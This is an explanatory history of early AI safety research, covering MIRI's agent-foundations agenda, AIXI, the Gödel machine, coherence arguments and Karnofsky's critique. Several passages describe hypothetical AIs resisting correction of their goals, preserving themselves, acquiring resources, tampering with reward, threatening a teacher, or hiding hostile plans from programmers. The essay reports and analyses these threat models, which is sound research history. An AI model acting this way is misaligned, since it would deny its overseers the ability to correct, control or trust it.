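# Why the early AI safety community favored mathematical agent theory

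## What mathematical agent theory is, and who chose it

Mathematical agent theory, which its researchers usually call agent foundations, uses logic, probability and decision theory to describe how an ideal or highly reliable agent would reason and act. An agent is any system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it ranks as better, such as a person or a chess program. From about 2000 to 2017, this research took up most of the technical effort of the first organizations working on catastrophic risk from AI, especially the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. These organizations worked on what is now called alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. They ran very few experiments on the AI systems of the time.

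*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, describes AI safety work before 2014 as largely theoretical and places the growth of experiments after that date. It also notes that AI research as a whole had been moving toward modeling systems as rational agents that maximize expected value, and that the safety researchers of the 2000s followed this trend. The trend largely explains why they wrote about agents, but not why people who expected AI to be dangerous put so much effort into proofs and so little into tests.

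### Proving and measuring

Formal work starts by defining an ideal reasoner precisely enough to prove what it would or would not do. The proofs apply to all systems that fit the definition, and only those. That includes systems nobody has built yet, but a real machine may resemble the ideal only loosely.

An empirical researcher trains a system, or takes one that somebody else has trained, and measures its behavior, such as how often it wins a game or does what an instruction meant. This gives a fact about an actual machine, but the measurement alone can't show whether that fact holds outside the test or for a much more capable machine.

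Most of the formal work builds on expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a courier can take the motorway, with a 90% chance of an early delivery (which she values at 10) and a 10% chance of a crash (which she values at −50). The expected utility of the motorway is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4.$$

A back road always gets the parcel there late but safely, which she values at 6, so she should take it. If the chance of a crash were only 5%, the motorway would come to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, and she should take the motorway.

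The calculation is easy because the courier starts with a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a value for each outcome, and the probabilities. Much of agent theory is about where those things come from.

### AIXI

The best-known answer for the probabilities is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent with unlimited computing power. Hutter, a computer scientist, described it in a 2000 manuscript and a 2005 book.

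AIXI and its environment take turns. On turn $k$ AIXI takes an action $a_k$, and the environment sends back an observation $o_k$ (a camera image, for instance) and a reward $r_k$, which is just a number. Rewards can be rare: +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing it, and 0 the rest of the time. The last turn is $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the next action in one line:

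$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that represents one hypothesis about how the world works, and $U$ is a universal computer that can run any program. The last sum includes every program that, given the actions, outputs exactly the given observations and rewards. AIXI learns by dropping programs from the sum when they fail to reproduce its past observations and rewards.

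Among the programs that remain, shorter ones get more weight. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long has a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, eight times the 1/8,192 of a 13-bit program. This is a quantitative form of Ockham's razor, in which simpler worlds are more likely until the evidence rules them out.

The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present turn to the last. The alternating sums and maxes to its left represent the planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the action with the best average. They alternate because AIXI will see each reply before it has to act again. The formula is the courier's calculation, except that the probabilities come from weighting every computable world by its simplicity, and the values are future rewards.

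AIXI is "ideal" in a fairly narrow sense. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its authors, explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight. Another agent may well do better in a particular world.

The model was attractive because it left little open, which gave people worried about machines that did not exist yet something definite to reason about. Hutter argued that because AIXI is completely formal, mathematicians could hope to prove things about how a superintelligent agent would treat people. He listed questions to start on, including whether it would threaten its teacher to get more reward and whether it would improve itself. He thought it probably would improve itself, since that would bring in more reward. Hutter also mentions that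 a measure of intelligence based on the same theory won an award from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called.

Nobody can run AIXI, though, and faster hardware would not help. The last sum ranges over infinitely many programs, some of which compute forever without producing the next output, and no general procedure can pick those out in advance. A weaker requirement is a method that gives a rough answer at any moment and eventually gets close to the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has. A quantity with such a method is called "limit-computable", and Hutter described AIXI that way in 2012. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI is not limit-computable by default. One problem is that finding out whether two actions are equally good is hard, even though choosing between them would then be trivial. The other arises when the future has no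 end, because the usual definition of an action's value then assumes that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter repaired the model by accepting actions within a small margin of the best and by changing the definition of value.

Hutter reports that a cut-down version of AIXI learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a very simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. But Genewein and colleagues consider brute-force approximations impractical, and they concede that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

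MIRI cared more about a different flaw, which is that none of the worlds AIXI considers contains AIXI. Each of those worlds is a computable program, and AIXI itself is not computable. In the mathematics, the agent is outside the world and interacts with it only by sending actions and receiving observations. A real machine is made of parts that the world can damage, and it has far too little memory to hold a full copy of its surroundings. (Genewein and colleagues credit a 2025 extension of the theory with addressing this.) The study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and smaller than it, was later named embedded agency.

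### The topics MIRI grouped together

MIRI's name for the core of its research was highly reliable agent design, or HRAD. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the institute's technical agenda, put four topics under that heading:

- Realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about a physical world, and pursue goals in it, when the agent is itself a piece of that world.
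- Decision theory: what makes one action the best available, given that a deterministic machine will only ever take one of them and the rest are what-ifs.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out, such as where a ball will come out of a complicated contraption whose full design is known.
- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how an agent can have justified confidence in a successor smarter than itself, whose choices it cannot work out in advance.

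*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022), a survey of the case for this research, quotes MIRI's Rob Bensinger on what the topics have in common. In his account, researchers take the standard formal models of agents and try to remove the simplifying assumptions, such as the assumption that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. The courier's tidy list of options and AIXI's place outside the world are two more such assumptions.

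The 2014 agenda also covered two topics that Soares and Fallenstein kept separate from HRAD: designing agents that accept correction from their programmers, and getting agents to learn what people value. They gave HRAD the most space because they thought it offered the most questions that anyone could work on at the time. None of HRAD's four topics required experiments on a trained AI system.

### The organizations

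Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, initially to build a safe advanced AI. It later switched to studying the dangers such an AI would pose, though Burden et al. could not establish exactly when. For several years its staff mostly wrote for the public, cultivated influential thinkers and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which became the largest funder of AI safety research, dates both the change of name to MIRI and the shift to full-time technical research to 2013. Burden et al. date the name change to 2012.

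MIRI was small. In a 2016 grant review, Open Philanthropy put MIRI's 2015 expenses at $1.65 million. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, estimated that $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones, which suggests that the core team was smaller than nine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's prospects. AI was one of several subjects it studied before it closed in April 2024. Bostrom, too, analyzed a superintelligent machine as a rational maximizer of utility. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public, and MIRI's agenda of the same year cites it repeatedly.

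LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning well. Yudkowsky had earlier run a mailing list called SL4, and from November 2006 he and Robin Hanson were the main writers on a blog called Overcoming Bias. His posts there became the starting material for LessWrong, which opened in February 2009. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, the forum peaked at a little over 15,000 pageviews a day, which is modest for a website. The forum was partly a recruiting ground for AI safety. According to the Alignment Forum's version of that history, Yudkowsky had tried working on AI safety directly and had made less progress than he wanted. He then turned to teaching the habits of thought he believed the work required, hoping to find and train people who could do it.

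### Evidence about motives

The people involved wrote a lot about their reasons, and these sources differ in what they can show. Research agendas were written to persuade other researchers, and fundraising posts to persuade donors, so both present the reasons most likely to persuade their readers. A recorded strategy meeting from the period is less polished, because the participants were talking to one another. Funders wrote their reviews as outsiders deciding whether to give money, so the reviews are good evidence of what the funders valued but weaker evidence of what had motivated MIRI. MIRI's staff also read Open Philanthropy's review before it was published. Among the memoirs, Sandberg (2024) calls his account in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, an oral history and warns that it will be neither unbiased nor complete.

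The reasons researchers sincerely give for their work may not be why they chose it. Soares and Fallenstein defended their topics partly on the ground that few other people were studying them. They published that defense in 2014, but Open Philanthropy dates MIRI's turn to this research to 2013. The agenda may record how the staff were thinking in 2013, or it may give a good argument they found later for work they already liked and were good at, and its text would look much the same in either case.

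Defenders of HRAD gave different reasons for pursuing it. Rice and Manheim sort the published and informal arguments into four, ranging from the claim that the research is of some use to the claim that nobody can align a smarter-than-human system without it. Proponents sometimes used more than one of these arguments, or left it unclear which they meant, and Rice and Manheim conclude that the main reason for pursuing the research is uncertain.

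A reason counts as a cause only if the choice would have been different without it. Documents rarely prove that, but a reason written down before the decision is better evidence than one that first appears in a later defense of it. Similarly, an admission that would have put donors off is stronger evidence than a line from a fundraising appeal. What people did once a reason no longer applied is also evidence, because if they carried on exactly as before, that reason probably wasn't what had kept them to their choice.

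## 2000 to 2011: the expectation that advanced AI would be designed by hand

Eliezer Yudkowsky began describing the kind of AI he expected before he founded MIRI, so his early writings can't have been meant to justify its turn to technical research in 2013. They are imperfect evidence, though, because he was about 20 when he wrote the first of them, and Burden et al. report that he now considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

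### Seed AI and the hard takeoff

In May 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced to a futurist mailing list that he had finished part of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a guide to building what he called a seed AI. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," he wrote. A seed AI is a hypothetical hand-designed AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code, with each version designing the next. It can start out well below human ability, as long as it has access to its source code and understands that code well enough to improve it.

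The underlying idea dates to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion". A hard takeoff is an explosion that happens fast. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) estimated that a hard takeoff would take weeks or hours, and a slow one months or years. He considered a hard takeoff the most likely outcome and expected a single seed AI to reach it first.

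How fast an AI would improve itself depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year, and each new version is a better programmer that needs half as long as the last. Then ten doublings take just under two years, and the last five take about three weeks in total. But if improvements get harder to find as fast as the programmer gets better, every doubling takes a year and the ten take a decade, which gives people plenty of time to notice.

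Nobody had data that could settle which of these was closer to the truth, and even people who took superintelligent AI seriously disagreed about the hard takeoff. Robin Hanson, an economist and research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute who shared a blog with Yudkowsky, argued against him at length in 2008. Hanson expected progress to come from many innovations spread across many groups, which would make it hard for one project to get far ahead of the rest. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

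Yudkowsky also argued that people designing a safe AI should plan for the fastest and most powerful AI, even if a hard takeoff was not likely. He compared them to the engineer of a toll bridge. Cautious investors assume that half as many drivers as expected will use the bridge, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks. An AI design that survives the worst case will probably survive the milder ones. In the worst case there is no second attempt, so the first version to take off must not contain any error that people can't recover from.

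This limited how much researchers could expect to learn from experiments. Engineers normally learn a great deal from things that break, but on this view the most informative failure would leave no chance to try again.

### Copying goals forward

Yudkowsky thought that built-in restraints, such as a rule against harming people, could not work on a seed AI, because a restraint is just more code, and the AI can edit its code. A feature survives rewriting only if the AI's current goals give it a reason to keep that feature. He imagined programmers adding code stating that the sky is green. A young AI would believe it, but a more capable one would eventually notice the anomaly and correct it. By contrast, if someone deleted a fast sorting algorithm, the AI would sooner or later reinvent it, because it is useful for almost anything.

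An AI with good goals can predict that adding bad ones would lead to bad results, so it has a reason to leave its goals alone. But the same reasoning also protects goals that are slightly wrong. If the AI treats its current goals as correct by definition, it has a reason to resist a programmer who tries to fix them.

A little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose each rewrite has a probability $\varepsilon$ of damaging the goals, and nothing ever repairs the damage. The chance that the goals are intact after $n$ rewrites is

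$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε, the chance that a rewrite changes the AI's goals, is one in a thousand, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. For a 99% chance of surviving a million, ε has to be about one in a hundred million. Testing is a poor way to establish a rate that low, because 95% confidence would take about 300 million trials without a failure, and those trials would be on early versions of the AI, which may not behave like later ones. A proof covers every case, provided its assumptions are true.

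The calculation depends heavily on assuming that nothing repairs the damage, and Yudkowsky did not assume this in 2001. He expected programmers to make fundamental philosophical mistakes, so he proposed a design that could recover from them. The AI would treat its stated goals as possibly wrong or incomplete, which would give it a reason to accept correction. It would also go through "wisdom tournaments", in which it had to make good decisions while running on deliberately damaged software. He thought an AI with a good enough architecture might learn the right values by asking its programmers questions and generalizing from their answers.

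In 2001, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would rewrite itself, and he informally described a long list of design features for it. To turn to mathematical proof, researchers also had to believe that an AI's builders must know exactly why it will be safe before they run it.

That belief is prominent in a chapter Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He observed that engineers can make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand, even though there is no general way to predict what an arbitrary program will do, or even to tell whether it multiplies numbers. Similarly, a civil engineer needs to know how to design one structure that will carry a 30-ton truck, not which of all possible structures would. Yudkowsky contrasted the civil engineer with an alchemist who had a recipe for turning lead into gold but no idea why it should work.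 He also warned against predicting an AI's behavior by imagining oneself in its place, since two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

Around 2010 the Singularity Institute argued that because computer chips are very nearly deterministic, it might be possible to guarantee what an AI was trying to do, including how it would rewrite itself, without guaranteeing that it would succeed. For example, nobody could prove that the chess computer Deep Blue would beat Garry Kasparov, since that depended partly on Kasparov. But someone could inspect the program and confirm that it was searching for winning positions and not losing ones.

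In a September 2011 interview on MIRI's website, the newly hired research fellow Luke Muehlhauser argued that for an AI to be safe, its way of making decisions has to be fairly clear and mathematically testable. He said this probably meant using decision theory rather than a "relatively opaque neural nets mechanism". But traditional decision theory could not handle an agent able to edit the code that makes its decisions, he said, so somebody would have to invent a better theory. The interviewer asked why the institute had not produced any AI code. Muehlhauser replied that most of the open problems were in mathematics and philosophy, and that the institute asked programmers who offered to help whether they were brilliant at math.

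Muehlhauser was promoting the institute, but he gave this argument about two years before the turn to full-time technical research.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already worked out how an AI could use proofs to improve itself. He named his design the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves. LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry describes it as a rigorous specification of a seed AI.

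The machine starts with a program that divides its time between two jobs. One is to act in the world, for instance by controlling a robot. The other is to search for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its own starting program, its assumptions about the environment, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A candidate rewrite can be any piece of code at all, including one that replaces the proof searcher. The machine runs the rewrite only if it has proved that

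$$E[U \mid \text{switch now}] > E[U \mid \text{keep the old program and go on searching}],$$

where $E[U]$ is expected utility.

Suppose the old program earns 10 points a day, and a rewrite would earn 12 but take five days to install, with no points in the meantime. With 20 days left, the rewrite would earn 15 × 12 = 180 points against 200 for the old program, so the machine keeps the old program. With 100 days left, the rewrite would earn 95 × 12 = 1,140 points against 1,000, so it switches.

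Even then the machine may have to wait, because the right-hand side of the inequality includes everything the old program might achieve later, such as finding a better rewrite. A proof that switching now is best therefore also proves that waiting is not better. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms.

The design also addresses the problem of copied goals. The machine evaluates each rewrite using its current utility function, so it would adopt a different one only if it could prove that the change would score higher under the current one. The same rule also preserves a utility function that the programmers specified incorrectly.

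A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. If its axioms are wrong about the hardware or the world, it can prove a harmful rewrite useful. It must also pass up any good rewrite whose benefits it can't prove, and Gödel's theorems imply that a sufficiently rich formal system always leaves some truths unprovable. In practice, the larger problem is that searching for proofs about realistic software is hopelessly slow. MIRI later worked on another obstacle, which comes from Löb's theorem and makes it hard for a machine to trust its successor's proofs. The Gödel machine gave people a precise statement of what they wanted, but nobody could build a useful one.

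Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber both wrote chapters for *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2007 collection about building machines with broad, humanlike abilities. Its preface loosely defines such machines as having, among other things, a reasonable degree of self-understanding. So the idea that an advanced AI would understand its own workings well extended beyond people worried about safety.

### Money pumps and coherence

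The Gödel machine has a utility function because Schmidhuber gave it one. The usual argument for expecting other advanced AIs to have one relied on coherence theorems from economics and decision theory. These theorems show that an agent whose choices avoid certain losses or inconsistencies acts as if it maximized expected utility.

In the standard illustration, the money pump, a collector prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay $1 to swap a painting for one she prefers. She starts with C and $100. A dealer offers her B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar, then C for A and a dollar. She accepts each time because she prefers the painting offered, and she ends up with C and $97. After 33 rounds of these three trades, she has C and $1.

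No set of values can represent her preferences, because A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. If A were instead worth $30 to her, B $20 and C $10, she would pay for two swaps and then stop, with her favorite painting and $98 left.

Probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. He would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather.

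John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known general result in the 1940s. They imposed four conditions on an agent's preferences among gambles:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which rules out the collector's circle.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
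- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

If all four hold, there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected value of $u$.

The money pump argument supports only transitivity, and the other conditions need their own arguments. Completeness is the most doubtful. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an agent can lack a preference between some options, without being indifferent between them, and still avoid guaranteed losses if it follows a policy such as never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. If he is right, an agent can avoid money pumps without maximizing any utility function.

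### From coherence to "drives"

The theorems set out the conditions for consistency, but people are inconsistent all the time. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to think that machines would do better. In a November 2007 talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), he described a self-improving system as one with a model of its own program, its hardware and the logic it reasons with. Such a system can write its own code and reason about a change before making it.

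Omohundro (2008) concluded in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to act like the rational agents of economics. A self-improving system with circular preferences may waste fuel driving between three cities, always preferring the next one, even if nobody is exploiting it. Since it can inspect itself, it can find the fault, and it has a reason to correct it because it could use the fuel for its other goals. Omohundro intended his conclusion to apply to sufficiently advanced AI "of any design". He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

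From there he argued that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions. Suppose an AI values only stamps and expects to collect 1,000 of them. If someone changed it to value coins, it would collect perhaps 10 stamps by accident. The AI judges the change by its current values, so it compares 10 stamps with 1,000 and tries to prevent the change. For similar reasons, it would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, since it can't collect stamps if it is switched off and can buy more of them if it has more money.

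Here Omohundro was predicting what a machine would do to the world around it. This went well beyond the coherence theorems, which describe only how an agent's choices fit together.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, set out the main objection in 2018. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to any history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. A function like this can be written for any behavior, so knowing only that an AI maximizes expected utility does not rule out any behavior. It does not imply that the AI will seek money or resist being switched off. Even the collector cannot be faulted if she values the swapping itself, since she got 99 enjoyable swaps for $99.

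The best reply is that nobody will pay for a twitching robot. People will want AI that runs companies or cures diseases, which means AI that chooses among many possible plans by their effects on the world. Such a system is worse off when it wastes resources, and it has a reason to get more of them. Shah agreed that the demand for useful systems was a serious reason to expect goal-directed AI. But this reply depends on a forecast about what people will build, so it is less certain than a theorem. Burden et al. add that humans are the most generally intelligent species known and do not obviously maximize a utility function, so general intelligence can evidently exist without one.

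Omohundro's argument, whether or not it was right, made theory look promising. If advanced AIs of every design end up close to the same mathematical ideal, researchers can study that ideal without knowing what the first advanced AI will look like. Uncertainty about the design then becomes a reason to study agents in general instead of waiting for real systems.

This expectation also made existing systems look less relevant. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explicitly set aside existing reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. They worried that such an agent might tamper with its own reward signal, and doubted that it could become superintelligent, since it had no model of itself. They were concerned with a future AI whose utility function would apply to states of the world. They would not have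 learned much about such an AI from experiments on existing agents.

### Neural networks before 2012

People had considered both hand-written and trained AI since the beginning of the field. Hall (2007) recalls that Alan Turing estimated how many working days it would take to program an adult mind directly, and then suggested programming a child's mind and educating it instead. Hall estimated that the education would take less than 1% of the effort of direct programming, but he still thought Turing's estimate for direct programming was not too far-fetched with modern tools.

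Neural networks were the best-known way of training a machine, and their history was discouraging. The perceptron of 1957 multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and output yes if the total passed a threshold. It could learn by adjusting the weights after each mistake, but it couldn't learn some very simple rules. One is "exclusive or", where the output should be yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold is $t$, then $t$ can't be negative, because the output must be no when both inputs are off. Both weights must be greater than $t$, because the output must be yes when either input is on alone. Since $t$ isn't negative, the sum of the weights is also greater than $t$, and the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

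Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published this limitation in 1969, and interest in neural networks collapsed for years. Networks with more layers can solve the problem, as long as the layers do more than add up weighted inputs, but researchers did not yet know how to train them. They eventually did so with backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the final error, then adjusts every weight to reduce that error.

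By the 1990s trained networks could read handwritten checks and play excellent backgammon. But they were still small and needed more data and computing power than most people had, and in the 2000s many researchers preferred methods with a tidier mathematical theory. Around 1990, Minsky wrote in *Logical vs. Analogical* that purely numerical networks were inherently deficient at reasoning. He considered purely symbolic systems deficient too, for different reasons, so the experts of the period had no successful hand-built alternative.

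Yudkowsky had a low but complicated opinion of neural networks. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued on a mailing list with a correspondent who expected memory, imagination and intuition to emerge from copying the brain's networks. In the 2006 draft, he compared early hopes for networks trained by backpropagation to alchemy.

Yudkowsky's post *Selling Nonapples*, from 13 November 2008, sometimes comes up in this connection, but it was aimed at Rodney Brooks, who built robots out of many small reflexes, with no central plan or model of the world. A leg, for example, would lift higher when it hit something. Yudkowsky complained that this design was mostly a list of things to leave out, so the programmer had to supply all the missing order. He much preferred the work of Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won a 2005 desert race for driverless cars. Thrun had created a programming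 language that had probabilities built in and let a programmer leave gaps for the machine to fill by learning from examples. He used it to write the software for a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines, and trained the robot in under two hours. Yudkowsky evidently had no objection to learning as such, and admired it when it took place inside a structure that somebody had chosen for good reasons.

Four days later he published *Logical or Connectionist AI?*. MinibearRex (2012) summarized the post for LessWrong readers as the claim that logical and connectionist AI are just two designs out of many. Yudkowsky predicted that traditional logical AI would never become generally intelligent, even on a computer the size of the moon. He thought a neural network was easier to analyze than a typical logic program. He scorned people who still presented networks as a revolution after 30 years without general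 intelligence, but he also wrote that this record by itself did not support any particular conclusion. His example of a design outside the dispute was the Bayesian network, which can learn from data and which researchers can prove correct from the axioms of probability.

He also cited this history as a reason to start safety work early. By his count, backpropagation arrived 17 years after the perceptron, although it looks obvious in hindsight. If a simple piece of mathematics can take that long, he argued, then believing that AI is 30 years away is no excuse for putting off the theory of how to make it safe.

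LessWrong readers have since argued about whether Yudkowsky expected neural networks to fail. His defenders point out that he was attacking the bad argument that a machine will be intelligent because it resembles the brain in one respect. His critics reply that someone who expected networks to work wouldn't have written about them like this. The critics seem to have the better case about his attitude toward networks, but he never ruled them out the way he ruled out logical AI.

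In 2001 he was mostly predicting that advanced AI would be designed by hand, rather than insisting that it had to be. By 2006 he was warning of a catastrophe in which researchers pile up algorithms that work, get an intelligent program without understanding it, and assume that it will be friendly, so he presumably thought AI could be built that way. The later success of deep learning counts against the prediction but not the requirement, although it made the requirement much harder to meet.

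In a table of assumptions in the 2001 book, Yudkowsky listed neural networks that the AI itself could not read as a comfortable assumption, because an AI that does not understand its own goal system can't easily rewrite it. The cautious assumptions, which he was designing for, included an AI with full command of its own goals and, in a separate row, thinking so opaque that the AI could hide hostile plans from its programmers.

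The evidence on neural networks had started to change by 2011, when a network from Schmidhuber's institute identified German traffic signs more accurately than human volunteers did. Muehlhauser mentioned road signs as a recent case of machines outperforming people, probably referring to this result, in the same interview in which he set neural networks aside.

The institute was also still open to fields other than mathematics. Muehlhauser's first contribution there summarized recent neuroscience on how the brain represents value, and he considered psychology, game theory and moral philosophy, among other fields, relevant to safe AI. He admitted that the subject was still too poorly understood for anyone to be sure which fields would matter.

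## 2012 to 2013: the Singularity Institute becomes a mathematics institute

At the beginning of 2011, mathematics was one of the institute's many activities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked the staff to describe everything they were doing and published his notes of the interview (Karnofsky 2011). Michael Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to sort out confusing research on subjects like diet. Yudkowsky was turning his essays on reasoning into two books. Others were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications, mainly to raise the institute's standing. A visiting fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, out of total spending of around $500,000 a year.

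The staff also listed theoretical questions, such as how a program could repeatedly rewrite its own code while keeping one overall goal. The later shift therefore changed how much effort the institute put into such questions more than it changed the questions themselves. In 2012 Muehlhauser, by then chief executive, told Reddit users that his organization was "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group". At that point it was mostly an advocacy group. By his count, fewer than five people anywhere were doing serious technical research full time on "Friendly AI", the institute's term for a superhuman AI that is safe and good for people.

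### What the donors wanted

With one exception, there is little evidence that the institute turned to mathematics because its donors wanted it to, although it relied on donations.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was already giving money by early 2011. That May, Karnofsky asked him whether he would rather see the institute raise awareness of the problem or develop tools to address it. "Clearly tools are more valuable than awareness," he answered (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). By tools he meant research results and safety mechanisms, such as a decision theory that would still work for a system able to rewrite itself, or a "tripwire" that an AI would not notice and that would shut it down if it started behaving strangely. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared the situation to having a terminal disease. He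 thought doing nothing was much worse than trying to build such tools too early.

The donor wanted technical research about twenty months before it became the institute's main work. But he was speaking to Karnofsky, and nothing in the exchange shows that he made such research a condition of his support. He also thought the institute had enough money for what it was doing.

The investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the institute took in over the previous year. Because this was between a third and a half of its income, his wishes could have mattered more than anyone else's. The interview notes include the sum but not his reasons, and no known document shows him asking for research or academic credibility.

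As for smaller donors, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met argued mainly that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the institute the best charity. (A one-in-a-billion chance of saving seven billion people is worth seven lives on average.) This argument would support anything the institute did, so it gave nobody a reason to prefer mathematical research to conferences. The people Karnofsky met may not have been typical, and the institute's staff told him in 2011 that they did not use the argument.

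Karnofsky, who was not a donor, made the plainest demand for credibility. In June 2010, GiveWell's blog had published his view that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good (GiveWell 2010). In the 2011 interview he told the staff that they had few "impressive" achievements, such as patents, commercial inventions or publications outside philosophy. He suggested that they develop speech recognition or translation software, which would earn money and prestige and hold them accountable to something other than their own intuitions.

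The staff agreed that they had to prove themselves, and said they were pushing to publish in academic journals. They were wary of making products, because anything useful for building AI might help somebody build a dangerous system first. A theorem about idealized agents would presumably carry less of that risk than a better speech recognizer, and it could still impress academics. That left mathematics as one of the few ways for the institute to earn outside respect, but nobody seems to have written this down as a reason.

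### Karnofsky's critique

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong on 11 May, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He considered reducing existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, a fairly promising area for charity. But he thought the institute's arguments would make an AI catastrophe more likely if people accepted them.

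Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had a formal argument that its AI was safe, and that 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked it. He still put the chance of catastrophe at over 90% once somebody switched the AI on, and argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, that cryptographers have proved schemes secure and later found that the proof was wrong or relied on a bad definition of "secure". Karnofsky added that the programmers might correctly encode values that turned out to be disastrous, or that the AI might have a faulty picture of the world that nobody noticed until the AI had already changed a great deal.

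Yudkowsky wanted proofs because there might be no second chance after a failure. Karnofsky accepted that premise but concluded that nobody should risk everything on a theory that had never been tested by experiment.

His other main objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent also calculates which action would maximize some quantity, but then carries the action out. In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky had reduced the tool to two lines of code, one to calculate a prediction and one to print it. If people could build a very capable tool first, it could help them work out how to make an agent safe, and they could use it to test a proposed utility function without letting anything act on it. Theory written beforehand might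 then be wasted effort. He complained that he could find almost nothing from the institute on this possibility. People often referred him to Omohundro's paper on AI drives, but he thought it assumed that an AI would have goals.

In 2011 Karnofsky, one of the institute's most persistent critics, also expected people to design advanced AI, including his tool, by hand rather than train it. He told Tallinn that learning general intelligence by trial and error seemed to require a perfect simulation of the real world. He thought it more likely that people would have to understand general intelligence well enough to formalize it, and then write the program. As evidence he cited chess programs, which at the time owed their strength mostly to algorithms people had worked out themselves. He disagreed with the institute about when to work on safety and what tools to use.

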